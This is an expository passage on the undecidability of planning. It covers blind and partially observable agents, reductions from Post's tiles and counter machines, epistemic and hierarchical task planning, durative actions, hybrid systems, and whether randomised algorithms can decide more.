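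An agent's belief is its probability distribution over the states. The gate example has only three non-empty sets of possible states, but each press of a button adds a digit to the front of the binary fraction for the chance that the gate is open, 1 for "open" and 0 for "close". After n presses, that chance can be any of 2ⁿ fractions. A search over beliefs may therefore never run out of new ones, unlike a search over sets of states.

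A problem can have infinitely many beliefs and still be decidable. For the gate, pressing "open" n times succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually exceeds any λ below 1. Undecidability arises because the digits of a belief's probabilities can record everything the agent has done, like a counter or a tape. A blind agent cannot read this record, but the final comparison with λ can test it.

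### Post's tiles as a blind planning task

Rote gives a short version of Nasu and Honda's proof, which Volker Claus had simplified in 1971. The proof turns a list of Post's tiles into a blind planning task with one action per tile.

1. Recode the words on the tiles, replacing each 0 by 01 and each 1 by 11. Every word then ends in 1. This matters because a binary fraction doesn't change when zeros follow its last 1, so two different words could otherwise give the same fraction.
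2. Let each tile's action operate a gate like the robot's, as if pressing one button for each digit of the upper word, from the last digit to the first. If the word has k digits and equals u as a binary number, the chance that the gate is open changes from p to (u + p)/2ᵏ. This writes the whole word in front of the earlier digits. A second gate does the same with the lower words. Let φ and ψ be the final chances that the first and second gates are open. The upper and lower rows match exactly when φ = ψ.
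3. Turn this equality into a probability of success. At the first action, the world enters one of three versions at random, and the agent doesn't learn which. With probability 1/2, it has one upper and one lower gate, which move independently, and the goal is that both are open. With probability 1/4, it has two independent upper gates, and the goal is that at least one is closed. With the remaining probability of 1/4, it has two lower gates and the same goal. The plan succeeds with probability ½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²), which equals ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)². This is 1/2 if the rows match and less than 1/2 otherwise.
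4. Raise the value for a match slightly, because the threshold problem asks for a probability strictly above λ. Let the world enter the construction from step 3 only half the time, so that a match gives 1/4. With probability 1/8, it enters a bonus state that counts as a success. Each action keeps it there with a tiny probability γ and otherwise causes permanent failure. With the remaining probability of 3/8, the plan fails at once. After m actions, the bonus adds ⅛γᵐ to the chance of success.

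The last step works if γ is small enough that the rest of the success probability is always a whole multiple of ⅛γᵐ. If the rest is below 1/4, it is below by at least ⅛γᵐ, so the bonus cannot lift the total above 1/4. The bonus does lift the total above 1/4 if the rest is exactly 1/4. Therefore, some plan succeeds with probability above 1/4 if and only if the tiles have a match.

For the three tiles used earlier, laying tile 1 alone gives φ = 1/4 and ψ = 53/64, so the probability in step 3 is about 0.416. The match 3, 2, 3, 1 gives exactly 1/2. The agent has to lay this row from right to left because each new word goes in front.

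Each version of the world in step 3 has four states, because each of its two gates is open or closed. All the versions, plus a start state, the bonus state and a state for permanent failure, make 15 states. Neary's undecidable lists have five tiles, so the threshold problem is undecidable for blind agents with five actions in worlds of 15 states. Another construction proves undecidability with only two actions and fair coin tosses, but it needs many more states.

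The tiles, and so the actions, still vary from task to task. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) fixes them too. Rote starts from lists of seven tiles by Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues, in which every match uses a particular tile first and never again. The problem remains undecidable even if only one word on that tile varies. Since the tile always comes first, Rote can build its effect into the starting distribution. This gives a single automaton, with seven states, six letters and a threshold of 1/7, for which no algorithm can decide for every starting distribution whether some word is accepted with probability above the threshold. In planning terms, the actions, goal and threshold are fixed, and only the agent's initial belief varies. Claus showed in 1981 that the problem is decidable with two states, and Rote leaves the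 cases in between open.

### The theorem for planning

In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) extended the emptiness result to planning. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold.

They extended this to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of an agent with imperfect sensors. After each action, the world moves to a new state at random and the agent receives an observation that may depend on that state. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on its past actions and observations. A blind agent is the special case in which every observation is the same, so an algorithm that handled all POMDPs would also handle blind agents.

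The theorem applies when there is no limit on the number of steps and a policy is judged by total reward, total reward with later rewards counting for less, average reward per step, or the chance of avoiding certain states. It settled a question that Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis had raised in 1987. In the longer version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) attribute the undecidability to the combination of an infinite or indefinite time horizon and only probabilistic information about the state.

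### Even a rough estimate is impossible

In the tile construction, a matching plan's success probability barely exceeds the threshold. For the row 3, 2, 3, 1, it is 1/4 + 2⁻⁵¹, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ above the threshold. Even distinguishing good tasks from hopeless ones is undecidable, as Condon and Lipton (1989) had already shown in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*. For any ε > 0, they construct automata for which either some word is accepted with probability at least 1 − ε or every word is accepted with probability at most ε, and no algorithm can always tell which.

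Their proof uses two-counter machines, and the plan has to spell out a halting run. For each step of the run, the agent repeats one action as many times as the value of the first counter, repeats another for the second counter, and then names the control state. A world with finitely many states can check that the control states follow the machine's table. It can't store counter values of unlimited size, so it uses a randomised test to check whether each value follows correctly from the one before.

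Suppose the world has to compare i repetitions of one action with j repetitions of another. In Rote's version, it tosses four fair coins and records only which of them have ever shown tails. It tosses the first coin twice for each of the i repetitions, the second twice for each of the j repetitions, and the third and fourth once each for every repetition of either action. It also tracks the difference between i and j modulo 12, which catches every error smaller than 12.

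- **Equal numbers.** If i = j = 16, each coin gets 32 tosses. The first pair of coins is exactly as likely as the second pair to include one that shows only heads.
- **Unequal numbers.** If i = 10 and j = 22, the first coin gets only 20 tosses, so it shows only heads with probability 2⁻²⁰. The third and fourth get 32 each, so the chance that either shows only heads is at most 2⁻³¹. The first pair is at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely to have such luck.

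The comparison counts as "different" if only the first pair is lucky, as "same" if only the second is, and as undecided otherwise. A run counts as "correct" if every comparison comes out "same", and as "incorrect" if every one comes out "different". Both outcomes are extremely rare. They are equally likely for a run with no errors, but a single error makes "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

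The plan therefore repeats the whole run many times. It succeeds as soon as one repetition counts as correct, and it fails if ten count as incorrect first or if the plan ends without a decision. If the machine halts, repeating its true run often enough succeeds with probability above 0.99, since at even odds the probability that ten count as incorrect before one counts as correct is only 2⁻¹⁰. If the machine never halts, every run the agent can spell out contains an error, and no plan succeeds with probability above about 0.005. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps, but a plan's length doesn't affect whether it exists.

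It follows that, for any constant c < 1/2, no algorithm can always estimate the best achievable success probability to within c. Such an estimate would show which side of the gap a task is on, once ε is small enough. An algorithm that always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2.

### Where the boundary runs

The threshold problem becomes decidable if the agent can observe more, has less time, or needs a different kind of guarantee. The table gives the results for agents with partial or no observation.

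| Question | Answer for all such tasks |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the goal with positive probability? | decidable |
| Can it reach the goal with probability one? | decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability one? | undecidable |
| Can it exceed a given probability? | undecidable |
| Can it exceed a given probability within a fixed number of steps? | decidable |
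| Can its discounted reward exceed a given amount? | undecidable, but an algorithm can approximate the best reward |

To succeed with **positive probability**, the agent needs only one lucky series of outcomes. A planner can therefore treat outcomes as choices, just like actions, and search the finite graph of states. *Decidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) lists this question and the next one as decidable in its survey of results.

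**Probability one.** The sizes of the probabilities don't matter here either, so finitely many sets of possible states replace the infinitely many beliefs. A policy must keep to sets from which the goal remains reachable whatever the true state is. It then has at least some fixed positive chance of success within a fixed number of steps, and repeating this endlessly gives success with probability one. For example, the robot can press "open" forever. A finite plan succeeds with probability one exactly when it works for every possible outcome, as in planning without probabilities.

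*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show that being able to reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to one differs from being able to reach it with probability one. A blind agent must start a cold machine. Each "wait" warms the machine with probability 1/2, after which it stays warm. "Commit" reaches the goal if the machine is warm and ruins it if it is cold. Waiting n times and then committing succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, but no plan succeeds with probability one. The set of possible states is the same after one wait as after a hundred, so an algorithm that tracks only this set cannot distinguish the two cases.

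Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that this question is undecidable, using a method that amplifies small advantages. The method starts with any blind task and the question of whether some plan for it succeeds with probability above 1/2. It then builds a new task made of rounds, in each of which the agent carries out a plan for the old task n times. Each round also has a hidden coin toss. On heads, the agent reaches the new goal if all n attempts succeed. On tails, it fails permanently if all n attempts fail. In every other case, another round follows. If a plan succeeds with probability 0.51 and n is 200, a round is about 3,000 times as likely to lead to the goal as to permanent failure. Increasing n raises this ratio without limit, and with enough rounds one of the two outcomes is almost certain. If no plan for the old task succeeds with probability above 1/2, reaching the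 new goal is never more likely than permanent failure. Rote uses this method to obtain the gap result for automata with only 15 states and six letters.

The question is harder than the halting problem. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) places it one level higher, at the same level as deciding whether a program halts on every input, so neither its yes-instances nor its no-instances are semi-decidable. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011) proved in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* that it is undecidable even for automata with a single random transition, but they also found a class of automata for which it is PSPACE-complete.

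**Full observation.** If the agent always sees the state, a policy needs only one action for each state. The best success probabilities are then the smallest non-negative numbers that are 1 at the goal and, at every other state, at least the average over the next states for each action. Linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, finds them in time polynomial in the number of states. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that the same method finds policies for many kinds of reward. The difference between probability one and arbitrarily close to one also disappears; for example, an agent that can see the machine waits until it is warm.

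If the number of steps is fixed, there are finitely many sequences of actions and observations, so an algorithm can find the best policy by trying them all. For POMDPs, the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states.

**Discounted rewards.** A discount factor such as 0.9 multiplies the reward at step n by 0.9ⁿ. If each reward is at most 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003, so an algorithm can approximate the best total by ignoring later steps. However, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) report in their overview of such problems, in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, that no algorithm can always decide whether the best total exceeds a given amount. A close enough approximation shows which is larger if the two differ, but no approximation can show that they are equal, and no algorithm can recognise all such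 ties. Because discounted totals can be approximated, Madani and colleagues limit their result on approximation to rewards without discounting.

### Plans that toss coins

A plan may include coin tosses, such as pressing "open" on heads and "close" on tails, but this cannot raise the best success probability. The agent could make all its tosses before it starts and then follow an ordinary plan. The coin-tossing plan's chance of success is therefore an average of the chances of ordinary plans, weighted by how likely each is to come up. An average cannot exceed every number in it, so if a coin-tossing plan succeeds with probability above λ, some ordinary plan does too. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between "open, open, close" and "open, close, open" succeeds with probability 1/2, the average of 3/8 and 5/8. The argument also covers policies that react to observations, since fixing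 the tosses in advance makes such a policy deterministic.

Memoryless policies are an exception. They choose each action from the current observation alone, so a blind agent without memory must apply the same rule at every step. With the cold machine, a deterministic rule either waits forever or commits at once, and both have no chance of success. A randomised rule can commit with a small probability ε at each step and wait otherwise. It succeeds with probability

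(1 − ε)/(1 + ε),

which is about 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

The averaging argument still holds, but the deterministic plans in the average have the form "wait n times, then commit". To follow one, the agent has to count, which a memoryless policy can't do. The coin thus substitutes for memory, and it does no better than the best plan for an agent with memory.

### Classes that can be decided

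Limiting the policy's memory makes all the reachability questions decidable. A policy with limited memory is described by finitely many numbers, the probabilities with which it chooses each action, and its chance of success depends on these numbers through polynomial equations. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can always decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The threshold problem is as hard as this question, even for memoryless policies. Asadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether policies with a fixed amount of memory can get arbitrarily close to probability one is NP-complete, as is deciding whether they can reach it exactly.

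To decide whether plans can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one, Asadi and colleagues give each action a rank k instead of a fixed probability. The action is then chosen with probability proportional to εᵏ, where ε tends to zero. In the machine example, "wait" has a low rank and "commit" a higher one. A suitable assignment of ranks has a short description that an algorithm can check quickly, so the problem is in NP.

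A limit on memory can rule out good plans. Other researchers leave policies unrestricted and instead limit how the world hides information. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, prove that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching the goal in these POMDPs to any desired accuracy. By the gap result, this is impossible for POMDPs in general.

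In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen for noisy hints about the tiger's position before it opens a door, which ends the game. If each hint is right with probability 0.8, a hint towards the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is behind the left door by 4. The algorithm cannot list all possible beliefs, because there are infinitely many. However, the tiger does not move while the agent listens, so the agent never loses information about the hidden state. The algorithm explores the possible beliefs as a tree and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of success. In parts of the world where an agent could stay indefinitely, either it can identify the hidden state more and more reliably, up to differences that no observation there reveals, or only finitely many beliefs can occur. This property is used to prove that the two bounds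 converge. As with discounted rewards, approximating the best probability does not show whether it exactly equals a given threshold.

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies goals that concern an agent's behaviour over an infinite run, such as visiting a charging station again and again or eventually avoiding a danger zone for good. Even the question of whether some plan achieves such a goal with probability one is undecidable in general. Suppose a blind agent starts in a safe state, and each step has a 1/2 chance of moving it into a danger zone that it can never leave. Both states remain possible forever, so tracking the set of possible states doesn't reveal that the agent will end up in danger with probability one.

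Their remedy is to require that the agent, with probability one, learns its exact state again and again. A system that resets from time to time and signals each reset has this property. Uncertainty then cannot build up without limit, and in the cases that Belly and colleagues prove decidable, an algorithm can work with the finitely many sets of possible states. They compared their algorithm with three standard reinforcement learning methods on a version of the tiger game, and none matched it. Each method trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about what longer training could achieve.

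## Plans over knowledge, task hierarchies and continuous time

Planning with random effects can be undecidable even in a small world, because a probability can encode everything a blind agent has done. Other planning features can also provide unlimited memory, without probabilities or whole-number variables.

| Feature | What can grow without limit |
|---|---|
| knowledge about other agents' knowledge | the number of possible worlds |
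| hierarchies of jobs | the list of jobs still to do |
| actions that take time | the number of runs of one action in progress at once |
| continuous change | the precision of a quantity |

### Knowledge about knowledge

In epistemic planning, actions change what agents know about the world and about each other. For example, a parent may want to collect a birthday parcel and let the other parent know without their daughter finding out.

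A state consists of a finite set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Each world has its own list of true facts. Links for each agent show which worlds the agent considers possible from a given world. The agent knows a statement in the given world if the statement is true in all the worlds it links to. To check whether agent a knows that agent b knows something, one follows a's links and then b's. The modal depth of a statement is the number of knowledge operators nested inside one another, so "a knows that b knows" has depth two.

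An action consists of one or more events, one of which actually happens, and each agent has links between the events it cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, which may refer to knowledge, and may change facts. Applying an action produces a new state, with one world for each pair of an old world and an event whose precondition that world meets. An agent's links join two new worlds if they join both their old worlds and their events. An old world that meets several preconditions produces several new worlds, so a state can grow.

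Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, illustrate this with two generals who can communicate only through a messenger. General a has decided to attack at dawn, but general b considers both "attack" and "no attack" possible. When a sends the messenger, either the message arrives or the enemy captures the messenger, and a cannot tell which. In fact the message arrives. The new state has three worlds:

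1. There will be an attack and the message has arrived. This is the actual world.
2. There will be an attack but the enemy has captured the messenger.
3. There will be no attack and the messenger is gone.

General a cannot tell world 1 from world 2, and general b cannot tell world 2 from world 3. So b now knows about the attack, but a doesn't know that b knows. If b sends the messenger back, a learns that b knows, but b cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. Each further message adds a world to the chain.

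| Messages | Worlds | Newly true | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | b knows of the attack |
| 1 | 3 | b knows of the attack | a knows that b knows |
| 2 | 4 | a knows that b knows | b knows that a knows that b knows |
| 3 | 5 | b knows that a knows that b knows | a knows that b knows that a knows that b knows |

A plan with n messages can achieve the goal that both generals know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on to depth n. No plan achieves common knowledge, which requires such knowledge at every depth, because the chain of possible worlds always ends in one with no attack.

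Each world is described only by whether there will be an attack, whether the messenger is with a, and whether the messenger is with b, but the length of the chain can store any whole number. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2019) gives an action that shortens the chain. Its first event keeps every world in which b knows of the attack. Its second event applies where there will be an attack but b considers "no attack" possible, and it changes "attack" to "no attack". In the chain of five worlds, the first event keeps the first three, and the second turns the fourth into the new end of the chain. The fifth disappears because neither event applies to it. A matching action that tests a's knowledge can then shorten the chain again.

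Chains that grow and shrink can act as the counters of a two-counter machine. In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), Aucher and Bolander proved that plan existence is undecidable with two agents, even if actions change only knowledge and never facts. Their states have three chains attached to the actual world, one for the current line of the program and one for each counter. Each link in a chain is a group of three worlds, which keeps the order readable when both agents' accessibility relations are symmetric. An action can lengthen a chain by pairing the worlds near its end with several events, which produces extra copies of those worlds. The actions' preconditions test the length of the program-line chain and, where necessary, whether a counter is at zero, so only the action for the machine's next step is applicable. The task has a plan if and only if the machine halts. An earlier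 proof, by Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen in 2011, needed three agents and actions that changed facts.

### How much knowledge an action has to test

Aucher and Bolander read the current program line from the length of a chain, using preconditions whose modal depth grows with the program. Later work reduced this depth. The following table covers tasks with several agents.

| Preconditions | Changes to facts | Plan existence |
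|---|---|---|
| no reference to knowledge | none | PSPACE-complete |
| no reference to knowledge | may depend on facts only | decidable |
| no reference to knowledge | may depend on knowledge | undecidable |
| modal depth one | none | undecidable |
| modal depth one | may depend on facts only | undecidable |
| modal depth two | none | undecidable |

If the conditions for events don't refer to knowledge, whether an event applies in a world depends only on the facts of that world. A planner with a goal of modal depth k can therefore ignore differences between states that appear only more than k links from the actual world. With finitely many facts and agents, that leaves finitely many kinds of state to search. The generals' tasks belong to this class, so a planner can decide whether they have a plan even though their chains have no maximum length. The search can still be enormous. *A Gentle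 Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives an upper bound on its running time that is a tower of k + 1 exponentials. Bolander and colleagues also present a proof that constructs a finite automaton accepting exactly the plans for a task. A planner can use this automaton to find a shortest plan or to determine whether there are infinitely many.

If actions also leave all facts unchanged, their order doesn't affect what the agents know afterwards. Repeating an action stops affecting statements of depth k after a number of repetitions that a planner can calculate. A candidate plan is then a list of how often to use each action, which a planner can check in polynomial memory. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber's *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* shows that the problem drops to NP-complete when each action has a single event or its events are linked in a chain.

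When actions can change facts, preconditions deeper than one add no computational power. An extra action can record, as a new fact in each world, whether an agent knows some statement there. Another action can then use these facts to evaluate statements one level deeper, and so on. By 2020, the only case in the table still open was preconditions of depth one with no changes to facts.

Achilleos proved in April 2026 that this case is undecidable too. The reduction from Post's correspondence problem, outlined earlier, builds the two rows of tiles as paths of worlds and then takes them apart. Since actions cannot write symbols, the start state must supply them. Each path ends in a loop that contains a world for 0 and a world for 1. The action for a tile copies worlds from the loop in the order given by the tile's word and adds them to the path just before the loop, which stays at the end.

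A precondition of depth one can test only a world and the worlds directly linked to it. Achilleos adds marker worlds linked to the path so that such a precondition can detect where the path ends. If a plan applies the action for removing a 0 to a path that ends in 1, the action cuts the last world's link to one of these markers. No later action can restore the link, so the plan can no longer reach the goal. With two agents, the links along a path alternate between them, and there are separator worlds between the symbols. The proof therefore works even when each agent's knowledge follows the strictest standard rules.

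With one agent, whether plan existence is decidable depends on whether the agent always knows what it does not know (negative introspection). If it does, nesting adds nothing, since "I know that I know p" is true exactly when "I know p" is. All the worlds the agent considers possible are linked to each other, and worlds with the same facts are interchangeable. An action that changes no facts can then only remove worlds, so a shortest plan has at most as many actions as the start state has worlds. Achilleos shows that the problem is NP-complete in this case. Without negative introspection, plan existence is undecidable.

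Limiting the length of plans also restores decidability, as does requiring that no world can meet the preconditions of two events in the same action. The second restriction stops actions from copying worlds. Public announcements satisfy it because they have only one event, which removes every world where the announced statement is false. Suppose Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both from 0 to 6, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. At first, six pairs are possible. Anne's announcement that she doesn't know Bill's number rules out 0 and 6 for her, which leaves four pairs. When Bill then announces that he knows Anne's number, only (2, 1) and (4, 5) remain, so Anne knows Bill's number too. A search over such announcements always ends, because each one either removes a world or changes nothing.

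### Task hierarchies

In hierarchical planning, a planner starts with tasks to do instead of a goal to reach. A hierarchical task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on their order. Some tasks are ordinary actions. Others are compound, and each has one or more methods for replacing it with a network of further tasks. For example, a method for "deliver the parcel" might consist of "fetch the parcel", "carry it to the lab" and "put it down", in that order. A plan is a sequence of actions that results from replacing every compound task, respects the ordering constraints and can be executed from the start state. If every method for delivering the parcel sends the robot through a locked door, the task has no plan, even if the robot has actions for going another way.

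A method may contain the job it replaces. For instance, "clear the office" could become "deliver one parcel" followed by "clear the office". The list of remaining jobs can therefore grow without limit even when the world has finitely many states.

Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that plan existence is undecidable for these networks. They reduced from the question of whether two context-free grammars can produce the same word. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing single symbols with strings, such as "X becomes aXb" and "X becomes ab". Starting from X, these two rules produce ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The first rule works like a method that replaces the job X with the action a, the job X again and the action b.

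1. Turn the replaceable symbols of both grammars into compound jobs and the rules into methods with a fixed order. Each letter becomes two actions, one for each grammar.
2. Begin with the starting jobs of both grammars and put no constraint on their order relative to each other, so that a plan can switch back and forth between them.
3. Let each action of the first grammar record its letter as a fact. It is applicable only if no letter is on record. The second grammar's action for a letter requires that letter to be on record and erases it.
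4. Add a final action, after all the others, that requires no letter to be on record.

The two grammars then have to produce the same word letter by letter, so a plan exists if and only if they have a word in common. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of grammars, which we can show using Post's tiles. The first grammar can replace X with a tile's upper word, then X, then the tile's name, or leave out the X to finish. The second does the same with the lower words. For the matching row 3, 2, 3, 1 from the earlier example, both grammars produce 110011100 followed by the names t₁t₃t₂t₃. The names ensure that both grammars use the same tiles, and the digits ensure that the upper and lower rows match.

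The facts in this task record at most one letter. The unlimited memory is in the unfinished jobs, which form one stack for each grammar. Two stacks can simulate any Turing machine, since each can hold half of the tape, but a single stack cannot.

If all jobs have to follow one another in a fixed order, a plan must finish each job before it starts the next. There is then only one stack, and plan existence is decidable. An algorithm can work out, for each job, which pairs of states (s, t) allow some way of doing the job to lead from s to t:

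1. For each action, list the pairs given by its preconditions and effects.
2. For each method, look for a series of listed pairs, one per job in order, in which each pair starts in the state where the previous one ended. If the series leads from s to t, add (s, t) to the list for the compound job.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The delivery robot's world has at most 128 states, so each job has at most 128² = 16,384 pairs and the procedure must end. A plan exists if the starting jobs, taken in order, can lead from the start state to some state. This method fails when jobs can overlap, because another job's actions may change the state partway through a job.

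Ron Alford, Pascal Bercher and David Aha showed in 2015 that the problem with a fixed order is EXPTIME-complete for plain facts. Without a fixed order, it is still decidable if a job can recur only as the last step of a method, because this limits the number of unfinished jobs. Thomas Geier and Bercher had shown in 2011 that the problem is also decidable if the planner may insert actions that no method contains, because it can then cut out repeated jobs and insert any of their actions that the plan still needs.

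### Actions that take time

So far each action has happened in a single step. A durative action lasts for some time, and other actions can happen during it. It can have conditions that must hold when it starts, when it ends or throughout. PDDL 2.1, the standard language for such tasks, uses dense time, in which there is always another moment between any two moments. Events that interfere with each other, such as one that deletes a fact and another that requires it, cannot happen at the same moment.

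Nicola Gigante, Andrea Micheli, Angelo Montanari and Enrico Scala showed in 2020 that the decidability of planning in continuous time depends on whether an action can start again before an earlier run has finished.

| Can an action overlap itself? | Time between interfering events | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| no | fixed minimum, or any amount above zero | PSPACE-complete |
| yes | fixed minimum | EXPSPACE-complete |
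| yes | any amount above zero | undecidable |

The number of overlapping runs can serve as a counter. Suppose an action called "hold" lasts exactly one minute, and a fact called "start due" is false at the beginning. A run of "hold" can start only if a start is due, and it deletes that fact. It can end only if no start is due, and it adds the fact. The plan therefore has to replace each run that ends before the next one can end, which keeps the number steady. Three further actions provide the counter's instructions:

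- **Raise:** make a start due without waiting for a run to end.
- **Lower:** after a run ends, delete "start due" without starting another run.
- **Test for zero:** begin an action that lasts longer than a minute and requires "start due" to remain false throughout. If any run of "hold" is in progress, it has to end during the test and make the fact true, so the test fails.

Two such actions give the two counters of a counter machine. In dense time, any number of runs can start within one minute. If interfering events must be at least a second apart, starts of "hold" are at least two seconds apart, because another event must come between them to make the next start due. Only about 30 runs can then be in progress at once, so the counter has a maximum. If "hold" can't overlap itself, at most one run can be in progress at a time.

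If no action can overlap with itself, a planner needs to track only whether each action is in progress and how long ago it started. A timed automaton, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s, can do this. It has finitely many control states and finitely many clocks, which all run at the same speed. It can compare clocks with whole-number constants and reset them to zero.

Clock readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, but most differences between them don't matter. If two clocks read 0.3 and 0.7, the second will reach 1 first, just as it would if they read 0.2 and 0.9. If they read 0.7 and 0.3, the order would be reversed. Only three features of the readings affect the automaton's future behaviour: the whole-number part of each reading up to the largest constant, which readings are exact whole numbers, and the order of the fractional parts. These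 divide the clock readings into finitely many regions. There can be exponentially many regions, but a search needs to store only one or two at a time. Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given control state is PSPACE-complete.

### Continuous change

A hybrid system combines discrete steps with quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's battery charge, which falls while the robot drives and rises while it is docked. Unlike clocks, these quantities can change at different rates, which can depend on what the system is doing.

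Two water tanks are enough to store an unlimited counter. A level of 1/2ⁿ metres in tank A represents the number n, while tank B is empty. Draining A at one metre per minute and filling B at half that rate until A is empty raises the counter by one, because B then contains half the original level, which represents n + 1. Filling B at twice the rate at which A drains lowers the counter by one. The counter is at zero when the level is exactly one metre. The tanks swap roles after each step. A second pair of tanks provides a second counter, so these actions can imitate any computer while only comparing levels with 0 and 1.

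Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton is enough to make reachability undecidable. A stopwatch is a clock that the automaton can pause without resetting. Reachability remains decidable for quantities with different constant rates if the system resets each one whenever its rate changes and never compares them with each other. The tanks fail the reset condition, because a tank has to keep its level when it switches from filling to draining.

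The construction depends on perfect precision. Representing the number 34 would require a water level of about 0.06 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. No real pair of tanks could therefore work as an unlimited counter, and undecidability is a property of the mathematical model. Some methods of analysis allow for small errors. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* tries to prove that a task has no plan by checking which states the system can reach within a fixed bound. Its tests allow a numerical perturbation of 0.01. A negative result rules out only plans within that bound.

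## Whether a randomised algorithm can decide more

The undecidability results so far concern deterministic algorithms, which always do the same thing on the same input. A randomised algorithm can also toss fair coins as it runs. Coins often make a program simpler or faster, which raises the question of whether they also let an algorithm decide plan existence in worlds where no deterministic algorithm can. Here the algorithm that looks for the plan tosses the coins, rather than the plan itself, and the planning task may involve no chance at all.

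The standard model of a randomised algorithm is the probabilistic Turing machine, an ordinary Turing machine with a second tape that holds an endless series of fair coin tosses. A run that halts has read only finitely many tosses. Each series of k tosses has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the chance that the machine outputs "yes" is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every series it can read before halting with "yes". For example, a program that tosses until it gets heads halts with probability ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, although it would run forever if every toss came up tails.

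### What a randomised algorithm can promise

Whether randomisation helps depends on what the algorithm must guarantee. Each guarantee in the table must hold on every instance of a class, with the probability taken over the algorithm's random choices.

| Name | Promise | Possible for an undecidable class? |
|---|---|---|
| majority | it outputs the right answer with probability above ½ | no |
| no errors | it never outputs a wrong answer, and it halts with positive probability | no |
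| certain halting | it halts with probability one | yes, but the answers may all be wrong |
| conditional accuracy | if it halts, its answer is right with probability at least 1 − ε | yes |

The certainty that a program will halt is useful only when combined with a promise about its answers. If the program also satisfies the majority promise or makes no errors, that alone makes the class decidable.

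### Simulating every series of tosses

Suppose a randomised program R keeps the majority promise. The following deterministic program decides the same class:

1. Start with n = 1.
2. Run R for n steps on each of the 2ⁿ possible series of n tosses. R reads at most one toss per step, so n tosses are enough.
3. Work out the fraction of these runs that have output "yes" and the fraction that have output "no".
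4. If either fraction is above ½, output that answer and halt. Otherwise, raise n by one and return to step 2.

As n grows, neither fraction falls, because further tosses can't change a run that has already halted. The fractions approach the true probabilities of "yes" and "no". Since the right answer has a probability above ½ and the wrong answer has one below ½, the right answer's fraction eventually passes ½ and the wrong answer's never does.

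For example, suppose that R, on some instance, tosses one coin per step until the first heads, then outputs "yes" if the number of tosses is odd and "no" if it is even. R outputs "yes" with probability 2/3 and "no" with probability 1/3, and the simulation outputs "yes" at n = 3.

| n | Fraction with "yes" | Fraction with "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

A randomised program that makes no errors is even easier to replace. The simulation stops as soon as any run halts, then outputs that run's answer. Because the halting probability is positive, some series of tosses must lead to a halt, and the answer cannot be wrong. Whether the halting probability is 0.9 or 10⁻³⁰ affects only the time the simulation takes. That time can be enormous, because at n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ series to try.

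In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* that a deterministic machine can list the members of any set that a randomised machine can list. Their randomised machine reads random digits and prints symbols, possibly forever. It lists a set if it prints each member with probability above ½ and everything else with probability at most ½. A deterministic machine can list the same set by simulating the randomised machine on all digit sequences of increasing length and printing a symbol once more than half the sequences of some length produce it. It follows that no randomised program can list the unsolvable tasks of a class where plan existence is undecidable, even in this weak sense.

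They also considered a machine that only sometimes prints exactly the right set in a single run. If it does so with any positive probability, a deterministic machine can list the set too. Suppose the probability is 0.3. Each successful series of tosses is infinitely long, but non-overlapping finite openings can cover them all with a total probability only slightly larger, say 0.33. Since 0.3 is more than nine tenths of 0.33, at least one opening leads to success with probability above 0.9. If a programmer builds that opening into the machine in place of its first tosses, the machine prints each member with probability above 0.9 and each non-member with probability below 0.1. The simulation then works as before. This shows that a suitable deterministic program exists, but it does not identify the right opening.

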